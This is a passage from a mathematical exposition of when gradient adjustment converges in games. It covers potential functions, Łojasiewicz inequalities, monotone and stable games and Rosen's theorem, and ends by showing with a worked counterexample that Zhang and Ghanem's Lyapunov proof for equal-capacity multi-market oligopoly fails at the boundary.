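Bervoets and Faure study best-response dynamics, not gradient adjustment. They prove that a connected set of equilibria is an attractor if and only if each of its points is a local maximum of P. A set is an attractor if every path that starts in some neighbourhood of it converges to it.

One of their examples has four people. Person 2 is linked to everyone, persons 3 and 4 are linked to each other, and there are no other links. In one equilibrium, person 2 supplies one unit, the others supply nothing, and the potential P is 1/2. If person 2 cuts their effort by 2ε and persons 1 and 3 each add ε, P rises by ε², so this equilibrium is not an attractor. In the other equilibria, person 1 supplies one unit, persons 3 and 4 supply another unit between them, split in any proportion, and person 2 supplies nothing. These equilibria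 form a line on which P = 1, and the line is an attractor.

We can test whether a set of equilibria is an attractor by checking only its "specialized" equilibria, where everyone's effort is 0 or 1. In such an equilibrium, each contributor's group consists of the neighbours who have no other contributing neighbour. The set is an attractor if it contains a specialized equilibrium and, in every specialized equilibrium it contains, the members of each group are all linked to one another. The equilibrium where person 2 works alone fails this test because persons 1 and 3 are not linked.

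Bervoets and Faure find that at least 99.5% of the 11.7 million distinct connected networks of ten people have a continuum of equilibria. About 68% have a single attractor, and the rest have between two and six, so in nearly a third of these networks the final outcome depends on the region where play begins.

Their results also cover other processes along which P rises, provided that velocity does not jump. Under gradient adjustment, velocity does jump when someone's effort reaches zero, but we can adapt the argument. If the benefit curve is strictly concave, a person's payoff gradient has the same sign as the slope of P in their effort, so P rises whenever efforts change. Paths also depend continuously on where they start.

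In the paper, a neighbour's unit of effort can also replace δ units of one's own. For two people, P is strictly concave when δ < 1, and the only equilibrium is globally stable. When δ = 1, the equilibria form a line. When δ > 1, the equilibrium where both contribute is a saddle. For δ = 1.5, the Hessian of P there is proportional to that of −x² − y² − 3xy.

### Smooth potentials and paths that never settle

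Even an infinitely differentiable potential can have peculiar rest points. The payoffs in the following examples are not own-concave, so some rest points are not Nash equilibria.

A strict local maximum of P is always stable, by the Lyapunov argument with a small ball around it. But it may fail to attract nearby paths. Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, give a function that, with its sign reversed to suit maximisation, becomes

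P(x) = −∫₀^{|x|} e^{−1/s²}(1 + sin(1/s²)) ds.

P falls as x moves away from zero in either direction, so zero is a strict maximum. But the slope vanishes wherever sin(1/s²) = −1, which happens at points arbitrarily close to zero. A path that starts farther out stops at the first such point it meets.

A maximum that is not strict can even be unstable. In another of Absil and Kurdyka's examples, P is zero along the whole line y = 0 and negative everywhere else, so every point on the line is a maximum. Off the line, P rises as x moves away from zero. Close to the line, the slope in y is zero at infinitely many values of y. A path that starts near the origin, with x and y both positive, cannot get past the next such value, so it never reaches the line, and x grows without limit. Such paths can start arbitrarily close to the origin, so the origin is unstable.

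Paths can also approach a set of maximisers without converging to any one of them. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, construct a smooth "Mexican hat" function with a path that spirals outwards towards the unit circle. If we reverse the function's sign to get P, then P has its maximum, zero, on the circle and is negative inside it. At distance r from the centre, the path is at angle θ = 1/(1 − r²), where the gap is L = e^{−θ}. As r approaches 1, θ grows without limit, so the path circles forever.

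Each lap shrinks the gap by a factor of e^{2π}, or about 535. Near the circle, the slope of P along this path is approximately L, so dL/dt is approximately −L² and L falls like 1/t. Each lap therefore takes about 535 times as long as the one before. The speed also falls like 1/t, so the total length of the path is infinite.

Analytic potentials exclude both the endless spiral and the unstable maximum. A function is analytic if it agrees with its Taylor series near every point, as polynomials and exponentials do. Łojasiewicz proved that near any point z such a function satisfies

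|∇P(x)| ≥ c|P(z) − P(x)|^ρ, for some c > 0 and 0 ≤ ρ < 1.

Suppose an unconstrained path keeps returning close to z, and let L = P(z) − P(x). Since L falls at the rate |∇P|² and the speed is |∇P|, the inequality gives

d(L^{1−ρ})/dt = −(1 − ρ)L^{−ρ}|∇P|² ≤ −c(1 − ρ)|dx/dt|.

Integrating shows that while the path stays near z, it can travel at most L^{1−ρ}/(c(1 − ρ)) farther. This distance tends to zero as L does, so the path cannot leave again and must converge to z. The argument does not apply to the spiral because its slope is only about L, which is smaller than cL^ρ for every ρ < 1 once L is small.

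If z is a local maximum, every path that starts close enough to it travels only a short distance, so z is stable. If the maximum is strict, there are also no other rest points nearby, because the inequality implies that P(x) = P(z) at any nearby x where ∇P(x) = 0. Absil and Kurdyka therefore find that, for analytic potentials, the stable points are exactly the local maxima and the asymptotically stable points are exactly the strict local maxima.

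Their theorem covers unconstrained paths, but we can extend the length bound to simplices. Each profile lies inside some face of the feasible set, such as an edge or the interior. Moving along that face is always feasible, so the projected gradient is at least as long as the gradient of P within the face. P is analytic on each face, so Łojasiewicz's inequality holds there. Because there are finitely many faces, the smallest c and the largest ρ among them work for every face near z. Each path on a product of simplices therefore converges to a single rest point if P is analytic in a neighbourhood of the feasible set.

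*On Gradient like Properties of Population games* (Benaim, 2014) proves similar convergence for a class of population processes in which agents switch strategies at smoothly varying rates. Neither result implies that every starting point leads to the same limit, and the coordination game with A and B has a polynomial potential.

### Global convergence without concavity

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality gives global convergence without requiring P to be concave. Without constraints, it states that for some μ > 0 and every profile,

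½|∇P(x)|² ≥ μL(x),

where L is the gap below the global maximum. It is Łojasiewicz's inequality with ρ = 1/2, holding everywhere instead of just near one point. At a rest point the left side is zero, so L is zero too and the rest point is a global maximiser. The gap falls at least as fast as e^{−2μt}, as it does for a strongly concave potential. The total length of the path is at most √(2L(0)/μ), so the path settles on one maximiser.

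Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, trace the condition to a 1963 paper by Polyak and give the example of minimising x² + 3sin²x. The corresponding payoff, −x² − 3sin²x, is not own-concave, because its second derivative, −2 − 6cos 2x, is positive around x = π/2. But the payoff's slope is zero only at x = 0, and the condition holds with μ = 1/32. The condition does not imply a unique maximiser, so global asymptotic stability requires assuming uniqueness separately.

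It must also hold for the potential as a whole. Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, study a version that compares each player's own slope with what that player could gain by deviating. This makes every rest point a Nash equilibrium, but there may be several. In one of their examples, both players try to minimise

(x − 1)²(y + 1)² + (x + 1)²(y − 1)².

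The cost is strongly convex in each player's own strategy. It is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The origin is an equilibrium with cost 2, but it is a saddle point. In a variant with an added term, the two stable equilibria have different costs, so play can settle at the worse one.

On a closed and bounded feasible set, once the rest point is known to be unique, the inequality adds little except a rate of convergence. If P is strongly concave near the only rest point, the inequality with the projected gradient holds everywhere for some μ. Near the rest point this follows from strong concavity, and elsewhere it follows because the speed has a positive lower bound. Showing that there are no other rest points is usually the hard part.

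*Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games* (November 2026) uses the inequality where concavity fails because of how people value outcomes. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference level. The value they place on an outcome is typically concave for gains and convex for losses, which can make a game's potential non-concave.

In the paper's example, three sellers choose quantities and face a random price of 0.5, 1 or 2. Each values its revenue relative to a reference level between 1.5 and 2.5. A shared term penalises quantities that differ from 5 or from one another. The potential curves upward where a seller's quantity is near zero, but gradient adjustment still has only one rest point.

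At a rest point, every seller sells at least 5. If someone sold less, the shared term and the value of revenue for the seller with the smallest quantity would both rise with that quantity, so play would not be at rest. When everyone sells at least 5, each earns at least 2.5 even at the lowest price, so every outcome is a gain. The potential is strictly concave in that region, so there is only one rest point, at about (5.62, 5.65, 5.91). If the sellers maximised expected revenue instead, they would sell roughly twice as much.

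The paper finds numerically that μ is about 0.18. Its algorithm, which is not gradient adjustment, maximises at each step a simpler concave function that touches the potential at the current profile and lies below it elsewhere. The sellers can add noise to their updates to hide their preferences. After 150 steps starting from zero, the average gap was 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ without noise and 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ with the strongest noise tested, which faded over time.

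The same inequality gives a convergence rate for gradient adjustment. The paper adapts it to constraints by replacing |∇P|² with a quantity that never exceeds the squared length of the projected gradient. The game has a weighted potential with weights 1, 0.8 and 0.5, which act as adjustment speeds. Since the smallest weight is 0.5, the gap falls at a rate of at least 2 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.18 times its current size, so it at least halves every four units of time.

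## Proofs that use distance to equilibrium instead of a potential

When a game has no potential, we need another Lyapunov function. The squared distance to the equilibrium works in monotone games, with or without a potential.

Let v(x) be the list of all players' payoff gradients at the profile x. A game is monotone if, for any two profiles x and z,

(x − z)·(v(x) − v(z)) ≤ 0,

and strictly monotone if equality holds only when x = z. In other words, when the players move together in some direction, their payoff gradients change in a way that on balance pushes them back. If x and z differ only in player i's strategy, the condition means that player i's payoff is concave in that strategy. Every monotone game therefore has own-concave payoffs, and its rest points are its Nash equilibria.

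### Why the distance falls

Let x* be a Nash equilibrium and let W = ½|x − x*|². Then W changes at the rate (x − x*)·ẋ. As in the potential proof, we split v(x) into the velocity ẋ and a normal part n, which gives

dW/dt = (x − x*)·v(x) + n·(x* − x).

The last term is zero or negative because the direction from x to the equilibrium is feasible. The projection removes only the part of the gradient that would carry play out of the feasible set. That part never points toward the equilibrium, so removing it can speed up the approach but never slow it.

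Since x* is a Nash equilibrium, v(x*)·(x − x*) ≤ 0. Therefore

dW/dt ≤ (x − x*)·v(x) ≤ (x − x*)·(v(x) − v(x*)) ≤ 0.

If the game is strictly monotone, the last inequality is strict everywhere except at x*. The velocity may jump at the boundary, but (x − x*)·v(x) is continuous, so on a closed and bounded feasible set it has a negative maximum outside any neighbourhood of x*. This gives the fixed rate of descent that a Lyapunov argument requires, so the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable.

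Gadjov and Pavel prove convergence this way. They also give a convergence rate for strongly monotone games, in which (x − z)·(v(x) − v(z)) is at most −μ|x − z|² for some μ > 0. In these games dW/dt ≤ −2μW, so the distance to equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as e^{−μt}.

For example, suppose two players choose x and y between −1 and 1 and receive −x²/2 − 2xy and −y²/2 + 2xy. Their payoff gradients are −x − 2y and 2x − y. If two profiles differ by a in x and b in y, the product in the definition is a(−a − 2b) + b(2a − b) = −a² − b². The game is therefore strongly monotone with μ = 1, and play spirals into the origin from every starting point.

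No potential can prove this, because the players' best responses form a cycle. If x = 1, player 2's best response is y = 1. Player 1's best response to that is x = −1, player 2's is then y = −1, and player 1's is then x = 1 again. An exact, weighted, ordinal or best-response potential would have to increase at each of these four moves and also return to its starting value, which is impossible.

In the same game, the projection can also speed the approach to the origin. Suppose play starts at the corner (1, 1), where player 2 would like to raise y but cannot. Then y stays at 1 while x falls to 1/2, which takes ln(6/5) ≈ 0.18 units of time. Over that time, the distance to the origin falls from 1.41 to 1.12, whereas without the constraint it would have fallen only to 1.18.

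### Rosen's theorem

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, gave a more general condition, which attaches a positive weight rᵢ to each player. A game is diagonally strictly concave for these weights if

Σᵢ rᵢ(xᵢ − zᵢ)·(vᵢ(x) − vᵢ(z)) < 0 whenever x ≠ z.

With equal weights, this is strict monotonicity.

Rosen assumed that strategy sets are closed, bounded and convex, and that payoffs are continuous and concave in each player's own strategy. These assumptions guarantee that an equilibrium exists. If the game is also diagonally strictly concave for some positive weights rᵢ, the equilibrium is unique. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the weighted gradients rᵢvᵢ(x) with respect to all the players' strategies. Rosen showed that the game is diagonally strictly concave for these weights if G + Gᵀ is negative definite at every profile, meaning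 that z·(G + Gᵀ)z < 0 for every non-zero vector z.

In Rosen's dynamic system, player i follows its payoff gradient at speed rᵢ, subject to the constraints. If the game passes the matrix test, every path converges to the equilibrium. Rosen's abstract states this result for "strictly concave" games, which is easy to misread as requiring only that each payoff be strictly concave in the player's own strategy. That condition is not enough, because the game in which both players receive −x² − y² − 3xy satisfies it but has three equilibria.

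The speeds need not match the weights when each player has a separate strategy set. If player i adjusts at speed cᵢ, we can use ½Σᵢ(rᵢ/cᵢ)|xᵢ − xᵢ*|² as the Lyapunov function. The speeds cancel when we differentiate it, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Gradient adjustment at equal speeds therefore converges too.

The choice of weights can decide whether the test succeeds. *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* considers firms that supply quantities xᵢ at a price of a − Σⱼ bⱼxⱼ, and applies the test with equal weights. For two firms, that version fails if one coefficient b is more than about 13.9 times the other. But if we set rᵢ = bᵢ, then

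z·Gz = −(Σᵢ bᵢzᵢ)² − Σᵢ bᵢ²zᵢ²,

which is negative for every non-zero z. So the equilibrium is globally stable whatever the coefficients and however many firms there are.

A game can also have a unique equilibrium and fail the matrix test for all weights. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) gives an example in which two players bid for a resource and each receives a share proportional to its bid. This is the lottery contest with a prize worth 1. The test fails wherever one player bids zero, and Altman and colleagues leave open whether the game is diagonally strictly concave.

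With equal weights, the condition holds whenever both bids are positive. For bids b₁ and b₂, the cross terms in G + Gᵀ cancel, leaving −4b₂/(b₁ + b₂)³ and −4b₁/(b₁ + b₂)³ on the diagonal, both negative. If we include zero bids, the condition fails whatever the weights. When player 2 bids zero, player 1 gets the whole resource with any positive bid, so its payoff gradient is the same at all of them.

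This calculation also covers a contest in which two players value the prize at 2 and 1, which has no ordinal potential. Dividing each player's payoff by that player's valuation restores the cancellation, so weights of 1/2 and 1 work. If each player must spend between 0.1 and 2, gradient adjustment converges from every starting point to the equilibrium, where they spend 4/9 and 2/9.

For more general bidding games, Altman and colleagues modify Rosen's condition to compare players' shares of the total bid instead of the bids themselves. They use the modified condition to prove that the equilibrium is unique when each player's benefit is an increasing, concave function of its share.

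Rosen's theory also allows constraints that the players share. Suppose several players claim parts of a pie, their claims cannot exceed the whole, and everyone wants more. Every complete division is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can take more while the others keep their parts. Rosen singled out "normalised" equilibria, in which the shared constraint has a shadow price of λ/rᵢ for player i, with the same λ for everyone. With shared constraints, the weights rᵢ help determine which equilibrium the process reaches, and diagonal strict concavity makes the normalised equilibrium unique for given weights.

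### Comparing profiles only with the equilibrium

The distance proof compares each profile only with x*, so it does not need the full strength of monotonicity. It is enough that

v(x)·(x − x*) ≤ 0 for every feasible x, with equality only at x*.

*Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions* introduces this condition under the name global variational stability. The name resembles that of evolutionary stability, a similar condition for populations. The condition implies that x* is the only Nash equilibrium, even if players' payoffs are not concave in their own actions.

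The second version of the prisoner's dilemma in the previous section is variationally stable but not monotone. Its potential is −2x − 2y + xy, where x and y are the probabilities of cooperating. At the equilibrium both are zero, and

v(x, y)·(x, y) = x(y − 2) + y(x − 2) = −2(x + y − xy),

which is negative everywhere else in the square. The potential is not concave, so the game is not monotone, but the distance to mutual defection still always falls.

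If the inequality holds only near x*, the same proof gives local stability. A version of the proof also works for a convex set of equilibria, which covers potentials that are concave but not strictly concave.

The drawback is that we usually have to know x* to check the condition. Gadjov and Pavel make this point about a similar relaxation of monotonicity, and note that quadratic games are an exception. In these games the payoff gradients are linear, so their derivatives are the same at every profile and we can check the condition without finding the equilibrium.

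### What the two proofs require

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of v(x) with respect to all the players' strategies. Like any square matrix, J is the sum of a symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (J − Jᵀ)/2.

A game has an exact potential when the antisymmetric part is zero at every profile. A game is monotone when the symmetric part is negative semidefinite at every profile, meaning that z·Jz ≤ 0 for every z. The antisymmetric part has no effect on monotonicity, because it contributes nothing to z·Jz. (On simplices, both tests use only directions in which each player's entries sum to zero.)

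If a game has an exact potential P, then J is the matrix of second derivatives of P, so the game is monotone exactly when P is jointly concave. In that case both proofs apply. The spiralling game above has no potential but is strongly monotone, so only the distance proof covers it.

In the opposite case, a potential proves global stability but distance does not. Suppose player 1 chooses x between −1 and 3, player 2 chooses y between −3 and 3, and both receive

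P = −x² − 4(y − 2x + x²)².

P has a curved ridge along y = 2x − x². On the ridge, P equals −x², so the ridge is highest at the origin. Checking the interior, edges and corners shows that the origin is the only rest point, which is enough for global stability in a potential game.

The ridge runs from (2, 0) up to (1, 1) and then down to the origin, so play that follows it to the equilibrium can first move away in y. Changing the players' weights does not prevent the distance from rising. At (1, 1/2) the payoff gradients are −2 and 4, so the weighted squared distance changes at a rate proportional to −2r₁ + 2r₂. At (2, −1/2) both gradients are 4, and the rate is proportional to 8r₁ − 2r₂. For the distance not to rise at either point, r₂ would have to be at most r₁ and at least 4r₁, which is impossible with positive weights.

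The distance proof also cannot cover games with several separate equilibria, because a monotone game's equilibria always form a single convex set.

### Matching pennies

If a game is monotone but not strictly monotone, the distance to equilibrium may stay constant forever. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose they show heads with probabilities x and y. Then

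dx/dt = 2y − 1 and dy/dt = 1 − 2x.

The only equilibrium is x = y = 1/2. The squared distance to it, (x − ½)² + (y − ½)², changes at the rate 2(x − ½)(2y − 1) + 2(y − ½)(1 − 2x), which is zero. An interior path therefore circles the equilibrium at a constant distance and completes each lap in π units of time. The equilibrium is stable but not asymptotically stable.

The boundary brings distant paths closer to the equilibrium, but only until they reach the largest circle that fits inside the square, which has radius 1/2. From the corner (1, 1), player 1 stays at x = 1 while y falls to 1/2. Play then leaves the edge and follows this circle.

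*Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013) analyses gradient adjustment in all games with two players and two actions each. In some of these games, paths are ellipses around an interior equilibrium. A path that starts outside the largest ellipse that fits in the square of mixed-strategy pairs hits the edges, slides along them and eventually joins that ellipse. In the remaining games, play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

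Even when play keeps circling, each player's average payoff converges to its payoff at a Nash equilibrium. Each payoff is a constant plus multiples of a, b and ab, where a and b are the deviations from the centre of the ellipse. Over a full lap, a, b and ab each average to zero, leaving the payoff at the centre. In matching pennies, the first player's payoff is 4ab, so both players break even over each lap.

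Strict monotonicity is impossible in any finite game where separate players choose mixed strategies. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, prove this by reversing one player's movement. Each player's payoff is linear in its own mixture, so for two players z·Jz contains only products of one player's movement with the other's. Reversing one movement changes the sign of z·Jz, and since neither value can be positive in a monotone game, both are zero. The proof extends to more players by induction.

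### Stable games and other ways of adjusting

In a large population, strict monotonicity is possible because people can affect the payoffs of others who choose from the same strategies. Hofbauer and Sandholm call a population game stable if

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all population states x and y,

where F(x) lists the payoff to each strategy. They describe such games as having "self-defeating externalities". If some people switch from strategy i to strategy j, the switch cannot improve the payoff to j by more than it improves the payoff to i.

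Rock-paper-scissors with a gain of w for winning and a loss of l for losing is a stable game when w ≥ l. Under the projection dynamic, the distance to the equilibrium is proportional to e^{−(w−l)t/2} while play stays in the interior. It shrinks if w > l and stays constant if w = l. With w = 2 and l = 3 it grows, so the paths end up on a loop that repeatedly touches the edges.

Hofbauer and Sandholm regard convergence as less general in stable games than in potential games. A potential rises under any process whose velocity makes an acute angle with the payoff vector, so it serves as a Lyapunov function for many processes. In a stable game, each process needs its own Lyapunov function. The table gives these functions for five processes in a single population. A strategy's excess payoff is its payoff minus the population's average payoff.

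| Process | How people switch | Function that does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | To a strategy with the highest payoff | Largest excess payoff |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | To above-average strategies, in proportion to their excess payoffs | Half the sum of the squared positive excess payoffs |
| Smith | To better strategies, in proportion to the gain | Half the average, over the population, of the sum of squared gains from switching |
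| Replicator | By imitating others who earn more | Relative entropy from the equilibrium |
| Projection | By the rule that produces gradient adjustment | Squared distance to the equilibrium |

In stable games, the first three processes converge to the set of equilibria. The last two are guaranteed to converge only if the game is strictly stable, and the replicator dynamic must also start from the interior.

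Play can fail to converge even if its velocity always makes an acute angle with the payoff vector. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a counterexample in rock-paper-scissors with equal gains and losses. People switch to above-average strategies, but they almost ignore a strategy if the one it beats has an excess payoff above a small threshold. The payoff vector is perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium, so the velocity can make an acute angle with it and still point slightly outwards, and play can settle into a cycle. For a broad class of rules, play does converge if the switching rates are the gradient of some function, because the outward deviations then don't dominate on average.

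This objection matters little for gradient adjustment, because the process is fixed and squared distance is already a suitable Lyapunov function. It matters more if we do not know exactly how players adjust.

Monotonicity is more useful than an exact potential when players affect one another unequally. An arbitrarily small change in payoffs can destroy an exact potential, but strong monotonicity holds with a margin, so it survives any sufficiently small change in the derivatives. Hofbauer and Sandholm note that Smith (1979) and Dafermos (1980) used monotonicity in traffic models where drivers on different routes delay one another by different amounts.

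The two-firm example shows how much asymmetry this allows. Suppose customers who come to market 1 for firm 2 also buy from firm 1, which adds kxy to firm 1's payoff. The cross-derivatives become k − 2 and −2, so the game has an exact potential only if k = 0. But it is strictly monotone for every k between −4 and 12, and Rosen's weights extend the result to every k above −6.

The distance argument also works when players do not observe everyone's strategy. In Gadjov and Pavel's network model, each player keeps estimates of the other players' strategies, follows its payoff gradient as if those estimates were correct, and moves both its estimates and its own strategy towards its neighbours' estimates. Suppose strategies are unconstrained, the game is strongly monotone with constant μ, and payoff gradients, including those based on mistaken estimates, change by at most θ times the change in their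 inputs. Then the squared distance to equilibrium, now measured over all strategies and estimates together, falls if the network is connected well enough that the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix exceeds θ²/μ + θ.

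## A case without an exact potential: firms dividing equal capacity among markets

The game has an exact potential when price curves are linear, but generally not when they bend. *Multi-market Oligopoly of Equal Capacity* (Zhang and Ghanem, 2020) claims that gradient adjustment is still globally stable for a wide class of curved prices if all firms have the same capacity. The conclusion is correct for smooth prices, but the proof fails at some profiles where one firm supplies nothing to a market that another firm supplies. Giving more weight to one term of the Lyapunov function repairs the proof.

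### The model

Each of n firms divides one unit of capacity among m markets. Firm i puts an amount xᵢₖ into market k, so its strategy xᵢ lies in a simplex. The total supplied to market k is sₖ, and the vector s of these totals is the aggregate strategy.

Market k yields a total revenue of Uₖ(sₖ), which the firms share in proportion to what they put in. Each unit therefore earns pₖ(sₖ) = Uₖ(sₖ)/sₖ, which we can call the price. Firm i's payoff is

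Σₖ xᵢₖpₖ(sₖ) − c(xᵢ),

with the same cost function c for every firm.

Zhang and Ghanem assume that each Uₖ is concave and differentiable, with Uₖ(0) = 0, and that c is convex and differentiable. They also assume that either c is strictly convex or all but at most one of the revenue functions are strictly concave. Concave revenue means diminishing returns, so the price never rises with supply.

Examples include a fishery whose licence holders all have the same equipment and divide their time among fishing grounds, and a taxi industry whose drivers divide their time among streets.

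Each firm's payoff is concave in its own strategy. Zhang and Ghanem omit the proof, calling it "straightforward but tedious", but there is a short one if revenue has second derivatives. Leaving costs aside, the second derivative of firm i's revenue from market k with respect to xᵢₖ is

(xᵢₖ/sₖ)Uₖ″ + (1 − xᵢₖ/sₖ)·2pₖ′.

This is a weighted average of Uₖ″ and 2pₖ′, neither of which is positive.

### An equilibrium that depends only on total supply

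Firm i's payoff gradient has the entries

vᵢₖ = pₖ(sₖ) + xᵢₖpₖ′(sₖ) − ∂ₖc(xᵢ),

where ∂ₖc is the marginal cost of supplying market k. If every firm uses the average strategy, s/n, they all have the same gradient, with entries

φₖ(s) = pₖ(sₖ) + (sₖ/n)pₖ′(sₖ) − ∂ₖc(s/n).

We want a function Φ of the aggregate strategy whose derivatives are φₖ. Since sₖpₖ′ = Uₖ′ − pₖ, the first two terms of φₖ equal (1 − 1/n)pₖ + Uₖ′/n. Integrating gives Zhang and Ghanem's function:

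Φ(s) = Σₖ [(1 − 1/n)∫₀^{sₖ} pₖ(t) dt + Uₖ(sₖ)/n] − n·c(s/n).

The integral of a nonincreasing price is concave, and so are Uₖ and −c. The strictness assumptions make Φ strictly concave, so it has a single maximiser, s*.

To see that every equilibrium is symmetric, take any two firms i and j at a Nash equilibrium. Because they have equal capacity, each could copy the other. Neither gains by moving towards the other's strategy, so vᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ) ≤ 0 and vⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) ≤ 0. Adding these inequalities gives (vᵢ − vⱼ)·(xᵢ − xⱼ) ≥ 0. But the prices cancel in vᵢ − vⱼ, so

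(vᵢ − vⱼ)·(xᵢ − xⱼ) = Σₖ pₖ′(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² − (∇c(xᵢ) − ∇c(xⱼ))·(xᵢ − xⱼ).

Neither term on the right can be positive. If the two strategies differ, they differ in at least two markets, and at least one term is negative. The strategies must therefore be the same.

At a symmetric profile, every firm's payoff gradient is φ(s). The profile is an equilibrium if and only if φ(s) makes no acute angle with any feasible change in the aggregate strategy. Because Φ is concave, s maximises Φ under the same condition. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium, in which every firm plays s*/n.

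Suppose two firms with no costs can sell in three markets, with prices 1000 − 10s₁, 1610 − 400s₂ and 1020 − 10s₃. The entries of φ are then 1000 − 15s₁, 1610 − 600s₂ and 1020 − 15s₃. If the firms use only markets 2 and 3, the entries for those markets both equal about 1005.1 when s₂ ≈ 1.008 and s₃ ≈ 0.992. The entry for market 1 is at most 1000, so neither firm supplies that market. At equilibrium, each firm puts about 0.504 into market 2 and 0.496 into market 3.

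The formula for φₖ also shows why the equilibrium is usually inefficient. Without costs, the firms' total revenue is greatest when marginal revenue, Uₖ′, is the same in every market they use. The equilibrium instead equalises a weighted average of Uₖ′ and pₖ, with weight 1 − 1/n on the price. With many fishing boats, the catch per boat is therefore nearly the same on every ground in use, even where one more boat adds little to the total catch. Zhang and Ghanem conclude that an owner of such a resource cannot collect the highest possible rent from several tenants without contracting over where they put their effort. The equilibrium does maximise total revenue when every Uₖ is a multiple of the same power of sₖ, because marginal revenue is then the same fraction of the price everywhere.

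### Why Φ is not an exact potential

Zhang and Ghanem put "potential function" in quotation marks when they introduce Φ, which is not an exact potential. An exact potential must match each firm's payoff gradient at every profile, but Φ does so only when all the firms use the same strategy. A firm that sells more than average in market k loses more revenue when the price there falls, so its marginal revenue is below φₖ. Φ depends only on the totals, so it cannot reflect this difference. By the cross-derivative test above, no other function is an exact potential either if there are three or more markets and a price curve is nonlinear over the relevant range.

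Zhang and Ghanem say without qualification that their game is neither a potential game nor diagonally strictly concave in Rosen's sense. This is true of the class as a whole, but many games in the class have one or both properties, and the original two-firm game has both.

### The Lyapunov function in the interior

Zhang and Ghanem's Lyapunov function has two parts:

V = [Φ(s*) − Φ(s)] + R, where R = Σᵢ|xᵢ − s/n|².

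The first part is zero when the totals equal their equilibrium values, and the second, the dispersion, is zero when all firms use the same strategy. Both parts are zero at once only at the equilibrium.

The gap in Φ would not be enough by itself, because it can be zero while the firms are still adjusting. In the original two-firm game, suppose firm 1 puts its whole unit into market 1 and firm 2 puts in 2/3. The total, 5/3, is the equilibrium total, so Φ is at its maximum. But firm 1 is moving capacity out of market 1 at speed 1/6, and firm 2 is moving capacity in at the same speed. The first version of Zhang and Ghanem's *Drivers learn city-scale dynamic equilibrium* (2020), which applies the model to taxis, used only the gap in Φ. The oligopoly paper, posted four months later, added the dispersion.

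The proof for the interior, where every firm supplies every market, also requires quadratic costs. Marginal cost is then linear, so the average of the firms' marginal costs equals the marginal cost of the average strategy. This would not hold if, for example, the cost in some market were x³. If two firms put 0 and 1 into that market, their marginal costs are 0 and 3, which average 1.5, but the marginal cost at their average of 1/2 is 0.75.

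With quadratic costs, the firms' gradient entries for market k add up to nφₖ. In the interior, projection subtracts each firm's average gradient entry, so the total supplied to market k changes at the rate n(φₖ − φ̄), where φ̄ is the average of φₖ over all markets. Hence

dΦ/dt = n Σₖ (φₖ − φ̄)².

This is positive unless all the φₖ are equal, which in the interior happens only at s*.

To find how R changes, let eᵢ = xᵢ − s/n be firm i's deviation from the average strategy. The deviations sum to zero over the firms, so anything that is the same for every firm, such as the price, drops out. Each firm's deviation also sums to zero over the markets, so the average that projection subtracts drops out as well. If A is the matrix of second derivatives of c, this leaves

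dR/dt = 2 Σᵢ Σₖ pₖ′eᵢₖ² − 2 Σᵢ eᵢ·Aeᵢ,

which is negative unless all the firms use the same strategy. In the interior, then, gradient adjustment makes the firms more alike and moves their total supply towards s*.

New York taxi records give some evidence that drivers do become more alike. Zhang and Ghanem sorted 6,001 street segments into ten groups with equal numbers of pickups and compared each driver's pickups across the groups with the overall pattern. Only 3.66% of drivers deviated from it by a large and statistically significant amount. New drivers started farther from the average than experienced ones, but the gap narrowed markedly in their second year. But ten groups of streets are a coarse measure of strategy, and drivers could become more alike by copying one another instead of following their payoff gradients. Zhang and Ghanem do not claim that people follow gradient adjustment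 exactly.

### Where the proof fails at the boundary

Zhang and Ghanem handle the boundary by dropping every market that has no supply and applying the interior argument to the rest. This does not cover profiles where one firm is absent from a market that another firm supplies.

The three-market game is a counterexample. It satisfies all of Zhang and Ghanem's assumptions, and revenue in each market rises with supply over the whole feasible range. The table shows a profile where firm 1 does not supply market 1.

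| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firm 1's supply | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Firm 2's supply | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Price | 999 | 1210 | 1011 |
| Firm 1's marginal revenue | 999 | 1050 | 1005 |
| Firm 2's marginal revenue | 998 | 970 | 1008 |
| Firm 1's velocity | 0 | 22.5 | −22.5 |
| Firm 2's velocity | 6 | −22 | 16 |
| Change in total supply | 6 | 0.5 | −6.5 |
| φₖ | 998.5 | 1010 | 1006.5 |

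Firm 1's marginal revenue averages 1027.5 in markets 2 and 3. It would be only 999 in market 1, so firm 1 stays out of that market and only shifts supply from market 3 to market 2. Firm 2 supplies all three markets, and its marginal revenue averages 992. It has too much supply in market 2, where the price falls steeply as supply rises, so it moves some from there to the other two.

Multiplying the change in each total by φₖ and adding gives

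dΦ/dt = 6(998.5) + 0.5(1010) − 6.5(1006.5) = −46.25.

Φ is therefore falling. Firm 1's deviation from the average strategy is (−0.05, −0.1, 0.15), and firm 2's is the opposite. The dispersion changes at twice the sum of the inner products of each firm's deviation and velocity, which is 2(−5.625 − 4.3) = −19.85. V therefore rises at a rate of 46.25 − 19.85 = 26.4, so it is not a Lyapunov function for this game.

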